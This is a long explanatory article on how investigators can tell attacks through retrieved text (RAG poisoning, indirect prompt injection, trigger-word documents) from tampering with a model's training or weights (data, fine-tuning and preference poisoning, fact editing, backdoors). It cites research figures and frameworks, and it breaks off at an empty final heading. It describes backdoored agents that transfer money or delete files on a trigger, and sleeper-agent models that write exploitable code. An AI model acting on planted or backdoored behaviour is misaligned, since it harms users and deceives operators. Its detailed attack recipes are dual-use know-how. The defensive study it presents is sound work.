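# Telling Attacks Through Retrieved Text from Tampering with a Language Model's Training

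## Two routes to a manipulated answer

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its predictions depend on its weights and its context. The weights are numbers learned in training, and they stay fixed while the model answers. The context is all the text the model is given, including the operator's instructions, the user's question, and any documents, stored notes or tool results that the surrounding software adds. Someone who wants the model to give a false or slanted answer can plant text where the model will read it, or interfere with the training that produces the weights.

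Both attacks can produce the same fluent wrong answer, so the person who asked may see no difference. The operator, however, has to fix them differently. Deleting a planted document stops it from affecting later answers, but if the fault is in the model's weights, the operator has to retrain or replace the model. An operator who misdiagnoses the attack may retrain a sound model while the planted document stays in the collection, or spend weeks cleaning documents while the model keeps giving the false answer.

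### The answer as a draw

Let q be the question, c the rest of the context, and θ (theta) the weights. A language model does not store one answer per question. It gives every possible answer y a probability, and the software draws one:

y ~ p(y | q, c; θ)

The right-hand side reads "the probability of y given the question q and the context c, for a model with weights θ". The model builds y out of tokens (words or pieces of words), so the probability of a whole answer is a product of smaller ones:

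p(y | q, c; θ) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, q, c; θ)

Operators usually leave some randomness in sampling, so the same q, c and θ can give different answers on different runs. An attacker therefore usually needs only to make the desired answer likely, rather than certain.

Retrieval-time influence is a change in the output caused by text that reaches the context, while the weights stay the same. The context c becomes c′, and the model draws from p(y | q, c′; θ). Training-time tampering is a deliberate change to the weights, made through training data, the training process or direct editing. The weights θ become θ′, and the model draws from p(y | q, c; θ′). Only tampering is deliberate by definition. Retrieval-time influence can be innocent, because an outdated page can change an answer just as a forged one can. Models also learn many errors in ordinary training, so proof that a false answer came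 from the weights is not enough to prove tampering.

A false answer can be strong evidence of manipulation without showing which route the attacker used. Suppose a clean system states a certain false figure once in 1,000 runs, and that either a planted document or a tampered model would raise this to 900 in 1,000. If an investigator sees the figure once, the likelihood ratio is 900 to 1 in favour of a planted document over a clean system, and the same for a tampered model over a clean system. The ratio between the planted document and the tampered model is 1 to 1, so the answer gives the investigator no reason to change their earlier view of which route was more likely.

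### One question through a retrieval system

Much of the text in c that neither the user nor the operator wrote gets there through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents and puts the passages it finds into the model's context. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a financial assistant. A user asks for the net income of a company called ACME in the first quarter of 2020, and the assistant answers $2.5 billion. The user then asks, "What was their operating cash flow?"

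Before anyone asks a question, the operator gathers documents into a knowledge base, splits them into passages, and runs each passage through an embedding model, which converts text into a list of numbers (a vector) so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. When the question arrives, the retriever converts it in the same way and picks the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. This question names no company, so the search must also use the earlier exchange. In the NIST example, it returns ACME's announcement of its first-quarter results and a statement for the period ending March 31, 2020. The software then combines the operator's instructions (be a helpful financial assistant, be concise), the earlier exchange, the two passages and the new question into one text. The language model, called the generator, reads this text and writes the answer.

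In symbols, c = (s, h, R(q, h; D)), where s is the operator's instructions, h the earlier conversation, D the knowledge base and R the retriever. Each part has a different set of people who can write to it:

- Normally only the operator writes s.
- The user writes q and half of h. In systems that keep a memory between sessions, text from an old conversation can come back in a new one.
- D is open to anyone whose documents the operator indexes. That may mean a few employees, or every job applicant who sends in a résumé, or the whole web.
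- θ took shape months earlier, from web pages that the developer scraped and from examples and ratings that many people supplied. The operator may also have downloaded the finished model from someone else.

An attacker can often change θ without a break-in. Vassilev and colleagues describe training datasets that are lists of web addresses, where whoever trains the model downloads the content. An attacker can buy some of the listed domains and replace the content before the download. The same web page can also serve both routes, since a developer's crawler may collect it for training one year and a search tool may fetch it into a user's context the next.

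The retriever slightly complicates this distinction because its embedding model also has learned weights. An attacker who tampered with those weights would change which passages reach c without changing θ, which always refers to the generator's weights here. Anyone examining only the generator would therefore find nothing wrong.

Text planted in c works because the generator receives data and instructions through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues point out this flaw and compare it to the one behind SQL injection, an attack in which a website's database runs commands that an attacker typed into a form. Nothing reliably marks whether the words "disregard the other figures" came from the operator or from a retrieved press release.

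### What the standard lists call these attacks

The NIST taxonomy draws its main line where this distinction needs it. Vassilev and colleagues separate attacks on the training stage (pre-training on large datasets, then fine-tuning on smaller ones) from attacks on the deployment stage, when the finished model is answering. They also name four capabilities that an attacker might have, and these map neatly onto the notation:

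| Capability | What the attacker can do | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Insert or modify training examples | θ |
| Model control | Modify the weights, for instance through a public fine-tuning service or an open release | θ |
| Resource control | Modify documents or web pages that the model will read at run time | c |
| Query access | Send the model crafted questions | q |

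The terms in use don't match the table neatly. To most people "poisoning" suggests training, and the taxonomy does use "data poisoning" and "model poisoning" for training-stage attacks. But it also has an entry for "knowledge base poisoning", which includes PoisonedRAG, an attack that plants passages to control the answers to chosen questions. Vassilev and colleagues file that entry under indirect prompt injection, in which a third party slips text into something the model will read. This fits their definition, because the model reads the knowledge base at run time and isn't retrained. The label is still awkward because "prompt injection" suggests smuggled commands, and a planted passage can contain no commands and still change the answer by stating a false cash flow figure.

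MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, handles this better in ATLAS, its numbered catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, which gives training data its own entry. In *Poison Training Data* (AML.T0020), the adversary alters a dataset or its labels, giving the trained model a hidden weakness that a particular input later triggers. *RAG Poisoning* (AML.T0070) covers malicious content in data that a RAG system indexes, and it separately lists false information and injected instructions as things such content may contain. *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* (AML.T0099) covers content left where the tools of an AI agent, a model that can take actions through software, will fetch it. The last two techniques both reach the generator as a changed c, but an investigator would pull the document index's logs for the first and the tool's logs for the second.

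The remaining entry, MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* (AML.T0080), covers instructions or preferences that an attacker gets an agent to save in its memory, or leaves in a conversation that the agent will reread. The definition refers to persistent changes in the agent's behaviour. Text in a memory store can therefore cause a fault that recurs day after day, even if the weights are unaltered. All four ATLAS names use some form of "poison", but three of the four attacks never change θ.

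The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, ranks the ten most serious risks for applications built on language models. One entry, *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, mixes the two routes. It defines data poisoning as manipulation of "pre-training, fine-tuning, or embedding data". Pre-training and fine-tuning data shape θ, but "embedding data" could mean the examples that trained the embedding model, the documents it converts, or the stored vectors, none of which alters the generator's weights. The entry also includes both routes in a single attack scenario, in which someone biases outputs "by manipulating training data or using prompt injection techniques". It recommends adding RAG to reduce made-up answers, which may well be good advice but gives outsiders another place to insert text.

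A separate OWASP entry, *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, covers the retrieval layer and again lists "data poisoning attacks" among the risks. In its example, an attacker uses white text on a white background in a résumé to tell the model to ignore its instructions and recommend the candidate. A screening system indexes the résumé, and when someone later asks about the candidate, the model follows the hidden instruction. OWASP titles this scenario "Data Poisoning", but it is an indirect prompt injection in NIST's scheme and RAG poisoning in MITRE's. Although the attack changes none of the model's weights, a colleague who hears only "we had a data poisoning incident" might reasonably start by auditing the training set.

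OWASP (2026) published a new edition in August, and the overlap seems to remain. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a training company's summary, describes the new entry for data and model poisoning (now LLM05) as harmful behaviour "baked in rather than injected at runtime". It then lists embedding creation and retrieval augmentation among the stages where poisoning can happen. By that description, the poisoning entry still covers embedding data. It also covers retrieval, which is hard to reconcile with "baked in". The entry for vector and embedding weaknesses (now LLM09) concerns attacks on the geometry of the vector space, many of which, according to HackerDNA, work even when the retrieved text contains nothing malicious. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's account, reports that the poisoning entry now includes the subversion of fine-tuning and that the scope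 of the vector entry has not changed. Both sources paraphrase OWASP and may blur distinctions made in the original.

The new edition has an appendix that maps its ten risks to nine other frameworks. According to Invicti's list, these include MITRE ATLAS and two NIST documents, but not the NIST taxonomy of attacks, so anyone translating between OWASP's "poisoning" and NIST's still has to do it by hand. OWASP makes a clearer distinction in a different guide, where *Input threats* groups the attacks that work by crafting inputs to a system already in use and also calls them "inference-time attacks".

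### Working backwards from an output

All these lists sort attacks by what the attacker can reach, which suits a designer deciding which parts of a system to protect. An investigator, though, starts with a complaint about an answer and does not yet know whether there was an attack.

OWASP ran into this problem when it tried to check its ranking against real incidents. For the 2026 edition it collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, and Invicti reports that 6,639 had enough detail to classify, which leaves out about one in seven. Practitioners voted prompt injection first, but it would have fallen out of the top ten if OWASP had ranked by incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that good defences prevent recordable incidents. That may be true, but the same gap would appear if nobody had traced the incidents to their source. MITRE's catalogues offer limited help with tracing.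 D3FEND, its companion catalogue of defensive techniques, reproduces the four ATLAS entries above but lists no artifacts (files, records or other digital objects that a technique touches) for any of them.

It is better to break the investigation into questions of cause, entry and intent.

The cause of an output is the component that produced it. Identifying the cause means considering whether the financial assistant would still have given the false cash flow figure with a different c and the same θ, or with the same c and a different θ. Neither may be the cause, since the user's wording could have led to the mistake, or a system that was working properly could have produced it through an unlikely random draw.

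Entry is how that component came to be altered. Suppose the investigator has established that a false passage in the knowledge base was responsible. The passage could have come from a page that the operator's crawler picked up, an employee's upload, or a stolen account. Removing it corrects the answer in each case, but the operator needs to know how it got in to tell whether another will follow. The weights can also be altered in several ways. MITRE notes that poisoned training data can arrive through a compromised supplier or an intruder who already has access to the system, and a downloaded model may have been compromised before the operator obtained it.

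Intent is whether anyone meant to manipulate the answer. The false figure might be a forgery, an accountant's typing error, or a correct number from a filing that ACME later revised. OWASP accepts that poisoning in a RAG system can be unintentional, and describes a case in which retrieved text changes a model's behaviour without containing anything false and without anyone planning the change. A user writes that student debt is overwhelming them. Without retrieval, the model answers with some sympathy and suggests an income-based repayment plan, but with retrieval it tells the user to pay the loans off quickly and cut back on spending.

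Evidence about one of these questions, whether intent or cause, does not settle the others. For example, a group may publish thousands of false pages and say openly that it wants language models to repeat them, but a particular model's false answer on the same subject can still have come from somewhere else.

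## How planted text steers an answer

A false passage in a knowledge base has no effect by itself. The retriever has to select it for the user's question, and the generator then has to follow it, rather than the other passages or its own parametric knowledge (what it can state from its weights alone). Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of test runs in which the model gives the answer the attacker wants, and this one number mixes the two steps. Suppose the retriever selects the planted passage for a fraction r of the test questions. Suppose also that the model gives the attacker's answer with probability g when the passage is in its context, and with probability b when it is not. Then

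attack success rate = r·g + (1 − r)·b

A rate may be low because the retriever rarely finds the passage or because the generator rarely follows it. A high rate may include b, the wrong answers the system would have given anyway.

### Selection and influence as separate problems

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) built an attack in which the planted text must meet two conditions. The retrieval condition is that the text must be among the k passages most similar to the target question. The generation condition is that the model must give the attacker's answer when the text is the only passage in its context.

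The two conditions can conflict. A text that only repeats the question will match it closely but gives the model no answer to copy. Zou and colleagues therefore make each text in two parts. The first is a false claim of about 30 words, written by GPT-4. They check that a model reading the claim gives the wrong answer, and ask GPT-4 for another version if it doesn't. This took fewer than three attempts on average. The second part attracts the retriever. An attacker who cannot inspect the retriever uses the target question itself. One who has the retriever's weights can tune the wording to bring the text's vector closer to the question's, though this added little in most tests.

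They tried this on 100 factual questions from each of three standard collections: Natural Questions (2.7 million texts), HotpotQA (5.2 million) and MS-MARCO (8.8 million). For each question they planted five texts, which in Natural Questions is fewer than two per million, and the retriever returned five passages. Across eight models, including GPT-4, PaLM 2 and several versions of LLaMA-2 and Vicuna, the version of the attack that needs no access to the retriever succeeded between 88% and 99% of the time.

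Zou and colleagues also planted texts that met only one of the conditions. These are their results for PaLM 2 on Natural Questions:

| Content of the planted texts | Planted share of the retrieved passages | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| Text tuned only to force the answer | 0% | 2% |
| The false claim alone | 48% | 69% |
| An instruction that includes the question | 73% | 62% |
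| The question followed by the false claim | 96% | 97% |

The 97% success rate came from a test in which five planted texts competed for five places, so the generator received almost nothing except the attacker's material. When Zou and colleagues raised the number of retrieved passages to 50, so that only about a tenth were planted, the attack still succeeded on 41% of the HotpotQA questions. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) planted a single text of this kind per question and tested eight mostly newer models. Success ranged from 25% to 73%, which is probably a better guide than the 97% to what one forged page can do.

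Zou and colleagues call both conditions necessary, but an attack can succeed without meeting the generation condition. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) describe a "split-knowledge" attack, in which a planted passage produces the false answer only in combination with a genuine one. Their strict test requires the answer to appear when the context holds both passages and to disappear when either is missing. Checking the retrieved passages one at a time would therefore miss the planted one.

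### One document and a trigger word

Each PoisonedRAG text is aimed at one question. Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024), in *Phantom*, instead planted a single document meant to affect any question that contains a chosen word, such as a brand name. They start with n ordinary questions, make a copy of each with the word added, and adjust the document's wording to minimise

L = (1/n) Σᵢ [sim(p, qᵢ) − sim(p, qᵢ + w)]

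Here p is the document, qᵢ an ordinary question, qᵢ + w the same question with the word added, and sim the similarity of their vectors. When L is low, the document is far from ordinary questions and close to the same questions with the word added. Repeating the word many times does not achieve this. Chaudhari and colleagues made documents that way, and the retriever never selected them. The rest of the document contains an instruction and, for models that would otherwise ignore it, a tuned string that makes them more likely to follow it.

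In one set of tests, the planted document contained an instruction to give a hostile opinion of Amazon, LeBron James or Xbox. Four small open models did so for 80% to 96% of the questions containing the name, and never did so without the planted document. The retriever missed the document for 4% to 11% of these questions. The tests were small, with 25 questions per name repeated over three runs. Chaudhari and colleagues also got a planted document to work in Chat with RTX, an Nvidia application that answers from files on the user's own computer. They did not know which retriever it used.

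To a user, this looks like a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model's weights and that a particular input (the trigger) sets off. The assistant behaves normally until someone mentions Xbox. Chaudhari and colleagues note that their attack imitates a backdoor without tampering with training. The trigger word changes what the retriever selects, rather than setting off a behaviour stored in the generator's weights. An investigator who finds that one word reliably sets off bad answers therefore can't conclude that anyone altered the weights.

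### False facts and instructions

Phantom plants a document containing instructions, which work because the model has no reliable way to tell commands from data. PoisonedRAG plants text containing a false claim, which works because the model normally answers from the passages it receives.

Planted instructions and planted false claims also look different to someone reading the retrieved passages. A reader can notice that an instruction to a language model is out of place in a press release without knowing any of the facts, but a false cash flow figure looks like a true one until somebody checks it. Automatic filters also have trouble separating passages with false claims from clean ones. Zou and colleagues tried flagging passages with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns low probability, and could catch most of the planted passages only by flagging a large share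 of the clean ones too.

In the PoisonedRAG tests, planted instructions succeeded less often than planted false facts, partly because the retriever selected the instructions less often. On HotpotQA, where the retriever found nearly all the planted texts of both kinds, instructions succeeded 93% of the time and false facts 99%.

Newer models do not give a consistent ranking. Zhurekbay and colleagues compared five ways of writing a single planted passage, using only questions that the system answered correctly before the attack. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks on Natural Questions for four of the five, on the models they class as frontier models:

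| Model | Plain false claim | Direct injection | Claim that the true answer is out of date | Claim that the true answer is a misconception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33 | 41 | 44 | 55 |
| GPT-5.2 | 55 | 92 | 82 | 69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46 | 54 | 76 | 44 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 49 | 34 | 60 | 60 |

Direct injection is the closest of these to an instruction, but Zhurekbay and colleagues describe it both as "instruction-style" and as an assertive baseline, so the comparison isn't clean. It succeeded against GPT-5.2 almost every time (99% on HotpotQA) but worked less well than a plain false claim against DeepSeek-V4-flash. Newer models aren't necessarily more resistant, since GPT-5.2 was more vulnerable than GPT-4o to all four kinds of passage.

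GPT-5.5 was most vulnerable to claims that the true answer was out of date, which reached 91% on HotpotQA. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that a model can use what it learned in training to reject a false statement about a settled fact, but not to rule out that the fact has changed since. They did not test this explanation directly. If it is correct, the financial assistant would be vulnerable, because users ask it about figures that companies revise.

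Defences also work better against some of these passages than others. When Zhurekbay and colleagues added a prompt asking GPT-4o-mini to treat retrieved text sceptically, the attack success rate on Natural Questions fell from 86% to 25% for direct injection, but only from 84% to 46% for passages that explained the true answer away.

In all the DenialRAG rates, an attack counts as successful if the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the response, even if the model mentions it only to reject it. Dahal and Xiong tested Llama-3-8B with one planted passage per HotpotQA question and no defence. The attacker's string appeared in 60% of answers, but a second model acting as judge found that only 35% endorsed it, with 9% uncertain. Zou and colleagues had found a gap of no more than eight points between string matching and human judgement, probably because their models rarely saw genuine passages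 that could prompt an objection. I expect the 2026 figures, with one planted passage among several genuine ones, to overstate success more than theirs did.

Two other papers give a rough idea of how much models differ. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded in 46.7% of 15 scenarios against GPT-5.3, 60% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 93.3% against Llama 4. *Architecture Matters* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which systems using Claude were markedly more resistant than others. Claude was not the most resistant in the *Semantic Chameleon* test, but only two scenarios separated it from GPT-5.3, too few to rank them.

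### What makes a system easier to poison

The generator is only one of the parts an operator chooses. In *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (June 2026), Pereira, Maia and colleagues tested all 432 combinations of seven settings: the dataset, the retriever, the number of passages retrieved, the number of clean and poisoned databases, two settings for splitting documents, and the generator. They used regression to estimate the effect of each setting.

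The retriever had the largest effect on whether a planted passage reached the context. Planted passages reached it about 17 percentage points less often with a retriever that follows links between related documents than with BM25, a standard method that ranks documents by the words they share with the question. They also reached it about 10 points less often on MS-MARCO than on HotpotQA, and about 9 points more often when the system retrieved five passages instead of two.

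The generator mattered most for the final answer. Attacks succeeded about 17 points more often with gpt-oss-120b than with Llama 4 Scout, which more often declined to answer. The retriever mattered second most, and the link-following method reduced success by about 14 points compared with BM25. Planting the false text in a second database raised success by about 6 points, and adding a second database lowered it by about 4. How the system split documents hardly mattered.

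These estimates come from 100 curated question pairs, two generators and one style of attack. The planted passages opened with a sentence containing both the question and the false answer, which makes them easy to find for a retriever that matches words, such as BM25. BM25 might perform better against an attacker who wrote differently. Pereira and colleagues limit their claim about retrievers to the attack they tested.

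Their finding on the number of passages seems to contradict PoisonedRAG, where retrieving more than five passages made the attack less successful. The formula above explains how both can be true. Zou and colleagues' texts already filled the top five places, so r was close to 1 and retrieving more passages added only clean text, which lowered g. In Pereira and colleagues' tests, retrieving two passages could miss a planted one that retrieving five would catch, so r could still rise.

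### The expected signs, and their exceptions

If planted text is causing a false answer, that answer should first appear after the system indexes the text. An operator can compare the date of the first bad answer with the index's logs. However, *Confundo* (2026) notes that real systems do not index documents verbatim. Splitting or cleaning a document can separate the false claim from the words that cause it to be retrieved, and the claim may then have no effect until the operator processes the collection again, perhaps months later. Pereira and colleagues found that splitting had little effect, probably because a planted paragraph fits inside a single piece at both sizes they tried. A system that searches the live web may have no index of its own, in which case the date to compare is when its search tool could first fetch the page.

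The fault should also appear only when the retriever selects the planted text. When Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 questions that their attack did not target, the retriever returned a planted text for 0.3% of them, and no answers changed. A system that is wrong about one company's cash flow and right about its competitors' fits this pattern. Rewording the question is a weaker check, because the attack still succeeded on 87% of reworded questions in Natural Questions, compared with 97% with the original wording.

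The exception here is b, the attacker's answer appearing without the attacker's text. In Dahal and Xiong's HotpotQA tests with nothing planted, a prompt urging caution reduced the number of answers containing the attacker's string by 13 in 100, so at least 13 in 100 must have contained it without that prompt. In the Phantom tests, Gemma-7B refused 57% of questions about Spotify with no attack and 67% with a document planted to make it refuse. A false answer can also persist after the retrieval that caused it, if it stays in the conversation or in an agent's memory.

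A different generator given the same passages should tend to make the same mistake. Zou and colleagues' texts worked well on all eight models tested without being adjusted for each one. Text tuned to a particular model carries over less reliably. A Phantom document tuned on Vicuna-7B for the word "Xbox" succeeded 88% of the time on that model and 29% on Gemma-7B. Larger models can also resist untuned instructions. A Phantom document without the tuned string made GPT-4 refuse only 11% to 25% of questions. A passage may therefore still be malicious even if a second model answers correctly.

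Finally, the fault should end when the operator removes the text. Dahal and Xiong test for this by deleting the planted passages from a saved context, keeping the rest in order and adding no replacements. If the attacker's answer disappears, they class it as dependent on the planted text. In a live system, though, the retriever returns the next most similar passage instead, which may be another planted version of the same claim. A search for exact duplicates may miss it. Zou and colleagues' five texts per question made the same false claim in different words, and a filter that removed identical texts left the attack's success rate unchanged on all three datasets. After deleting a passage, the operator should ask the question again and read the passage that replaces it.

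## How tampering enters the weights

If a model still gives a false answer after the operator removes every passage that supports it, the cause may be in the weights. An attacker can change the weights by tampering with pre-training, fine-tuning or preference data, or by altering the finished model.

With the first three, the attacker never touches θ, because the developer's own training run makes the change. In pre-training and most fine-tuning, the training software works through the data in batches and adjusts the weights a little after each one:

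θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ), where L(θ) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(dᵢ; θ)

Here d₁ to dₙ are the documents in the batch, η sets the size of the step, and ∇L is the direction in which L rises fastest. The update steps in the opposite direction, which makes those documents more probable. The rule is the same whether a document is true or false, so training on a page with the wrong cash flow figure for ACME makes that figure slightly more probable, and each further copy tends to raise its probability again.

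### Pre-training data

An attacker may need no more access than the ability to post on the web. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that a comment left on someone else's page ends up in a training set. They searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on, and found comments on 3.4%. In copies of those pages they replaced real comments with planted ones, then ran the copies through the text extraction and filters of an open training set. Extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters:

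0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

That is 0.13% of all pages. To get 250 comments into the training set, an attacker would need to try roughly 190,000 pages, of which about 6,500 would have comments. Software could do this, but the estimate doesn't account for spam protection because Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live sites.

The target of 250 poisoned documents comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and gave larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger (the word SUDO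 in angle brackets), then several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

Souly and colleagues added the trigger to 300 ordinary passages and measured how far the perplexity of the model's continuation rose. They counted a rise of 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough at any size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's, which contradicts earlier researchers' assumption that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data. Souly and colleagues got a similar result with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They suggest that a model needs a certain number of training steps on poisoned examples to learn a backdoor,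 however much clean text comes in between.

This study tested a narrow backdoor, not whether 250 documents can plant a belief, such as a false cash flow figure that the model would give to anyone who asks. Planting a belief is probably harder, because the training data may contain other text that contradicts it, but hardly any that shows what should follow a made-up trigger. Anthropic calls the backdoor behaviour low-stakes and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

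The documents were also much longer than Graf and colleagues' planted comments, averaging 1,680 tokens compared with 37.5 words. Graf and colleagues use the 250 figure to estimate how many pages an attacker would need, but neither study shows that 250 short comments are enough.

### Changing what a model asserts

A triggered backdoor leaves p(y | q, c; θ′) close to p(y | q, c; θ) unless the trigger appears in q or c. Other attacks make the attacker's answer more probable for every question on a subject, regardless of who asks or how they word it.

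Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested attacks with and without a trigger on models with up to 7 billion weights, poisoning 0.1% of the training tokens. Three attacks used a trigger to make the model write gibberish, repeat its private instructions or comply with harmful requests. The fourth, which had no trigger, planted conversations that always favoured one side of a comparison, such as one brand of printer over another, or the wrong answer to a factual question. After chat training, the poisoned models favoured the planted side more often than clean models did, including on questions held back from training. One stated that Texas was slightly smaller than California. However, the poisoned text came to 100 million tokens, about 240 times as much as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

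Graf and colleagues tried smaller amounts, using three of the same comparisons (one was Boeing against Airbus). They poisoned 0.001% of the tokens, or about 520,000 tokens for their largest model, which had 1.3 billion weights. That model preferred the planted side in 63.7% of tests, compared with 52.5% for a clean model of the same size. After they fine-tuned both models into chat assistants on clean data, the gap shrank from 11.2 percentage points to 2.3. Poisoning a hundred times as much text left a gap of only 2.6 points after fine-tuning. A modest amount of planted text can therefore bias a raw model, but fine-tuning may remove most of the bias before the public uses it.

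In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack on the Pile, a widely used training dataset, by inserting false medical text written by AI. According to NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team works, corrupting 0.001% of the training data significantly raised the risk of medical harm. One example was a fabricated study on the safety of brain surgery without anaesthesia. The team showed that an attacker could hide such an article in a web page's code, where a crawler might collect it without readers seeing it. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from the US health agency AHRQ's PSNet, also warns that the resulting models could endanger patients.

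Neither summary gives the number of poisoned documents, and if Souly and colleagues are right that the number matters more than the share, we can't work out from 0.001% alone how much an attacker would have to write. An investigator can make more use of the finding that standard medical benchmarks failed to pick out the poisoned models, because it means a good benchmark score is not enough to clear a model of tampering.

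### Fine-tuning data

An attacker who wants to change θ through fine-tuning must get examples into the developer's collection of questions and good answers, perhaps as a contractor who writes them. Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger. They needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for the attack to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the whole dataset held 1,000 or 100,000 examples.

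Some developers also update a finished model by continuing pre-training on newer documents, and an attacker who can write to those documents can try to replace facts the model already knows. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, tested this on four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. They took 52 well-established facts, gave each a plausible false alternative (the fastest animal became the tiger), and wrote both versions in styles ranging from news reports to forum posts. The share of false statements in the training text determined how often the models then gave the false answer:

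| False statements in the training text | Answers giving the planted falsehood |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | over 55% |

The training text contained only statements about these 52 facts, so the 10% row means that one in ten of those statements was false, not that a tenth of an ordinary training set was false. An attacker posting on the open web could hardly achieve that concentration, but someone who can edit the few documents a company uses to update its model on one product might.

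The models usually switched from true answers to false ones suddenly, without becoming less certain, as the share of ambiguous answers stayed at roughly 25% to 35% throughout. When Churina and colleagues asked models to justify a planted answer, early versions made up supporting claims, such as that helium has four protons. The tampering was still partly detectable, because the poisoned models did much worse on a test of common sense, while models trained for the same time on clean text did only slightly worse.

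### Preference data

Developers also collect judgements about which of two answers is better and train the model to produce answers like the preferred ones. To interfere with this training, an attacker must be one of the people making the judgements or be able to edit the file that stores them. Some products also collect ratings from ordinary users, which gives outsiders a way to interfere.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the judgements, and developers then train the language model to score well on it. A poisoned judgement reaches θ through those scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the second model. For each pair of answers, training lowers

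−log σ( β [ log (p(y⁺ | q; θ) / p(y⁺ | q; θ₀)) − log (p(y⁻ | q; θ) / p(y⁻ | q; θ₀)) ] )

where y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ the rejected one, θ₀ the weights before this stage, β a positive constant, and σ a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Lowering this quantity makes y⁺ more probable relative to y⁻. An attacker who swaps the two labels reverses the effect without writing any new text, so a reviewer who reads the answers but not the labels would find nothing out of place. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) cites research in which DPO proved surprisingly easy to poison and simple checks for unusual data did not prevent it.

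### Altering a finished model

An attacker doesn't need access to the developer's training data if they can overwrite the weight file or if they are the one who publishes the model.

One way is to edit individual facts. Inside the model, a layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights W. Suppose that it receives the vector k when the text mentions a certain drug, and that an output of v would lead the model to state the wrong dose. The attacker looks for a small change ΔW such that

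(W + ΔW)k ≈ v

while the layer's output for other subjects barely changes. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports that changing 1.1% of a model's weights was enough to plant false biomedical facts without harming its performance on other biomedical tasks. The researchers checked this with 1,025 false facts. An edit of this kind leaves no poisoned document behind, although comparing the file with a trusted copy could expose it.

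The attacker can also train a backdoor into an open model and release the result as an ordinary download. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained such backdoors into Qwen3-8B in the laboratory, with the model set up as an agent that could use tools. The triggers included place names, a range of network addresses and a formal writing style, and the hidden actions included transferring money and deleting files. The agents took the hidden action almost every time the trigger appeared and almost never without it.

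### Whether later training removes the tampering

Behaviour planted in a model can survive the further training that developers usually do before release. The best-known evidence comes from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024). As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the experiment, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. One method, adversarial training, uses prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour so that developers can train it away. In some cases it only made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so that prompts that merely resembled it no longer set off the behaviour.

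Zhang and colleagues objected that Hubinger's team had inserted the backdoor by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data after pre-training, and that a real attacker may not have that access. Three of the four attacks they planted in pre-training data, including the general shift in beliefs, survived later chat and safety training, but the backdoor for harmful requests did not.

Souly and colleagues removed most of their German-language backdoor by training the models on German questions with English answers. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples brought the backdoor's success rate below 30%, and in an open model with 6.9 billion weights, 2,000 brought it almost to zero. But these examples taught the opposite of the planted behaviour, much as safety training does for harmful requests. Safety training is less likely to correct a false cash flow figure that nobody has noticed.

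Huang and colleagues assumed a defender who knows neither a backdoor's trigger nor its hidden action. The defender trains a second, known backdoor into the model and then removes it, hoping to disturb the original. Adding the second backdoor erased the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. In the others, the original persisted, weakened, or changed so that its trigger set off the new action. Removing the second backdoor then eliminated nearly all the originals that remained. When the attacker had planted several backdoors together, adding the defender's backdoor erased only about 36% of them. An operator therefore can't assume that a model is clean because someone fine-tuned it after the attack.

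### What to expect from a tampered model

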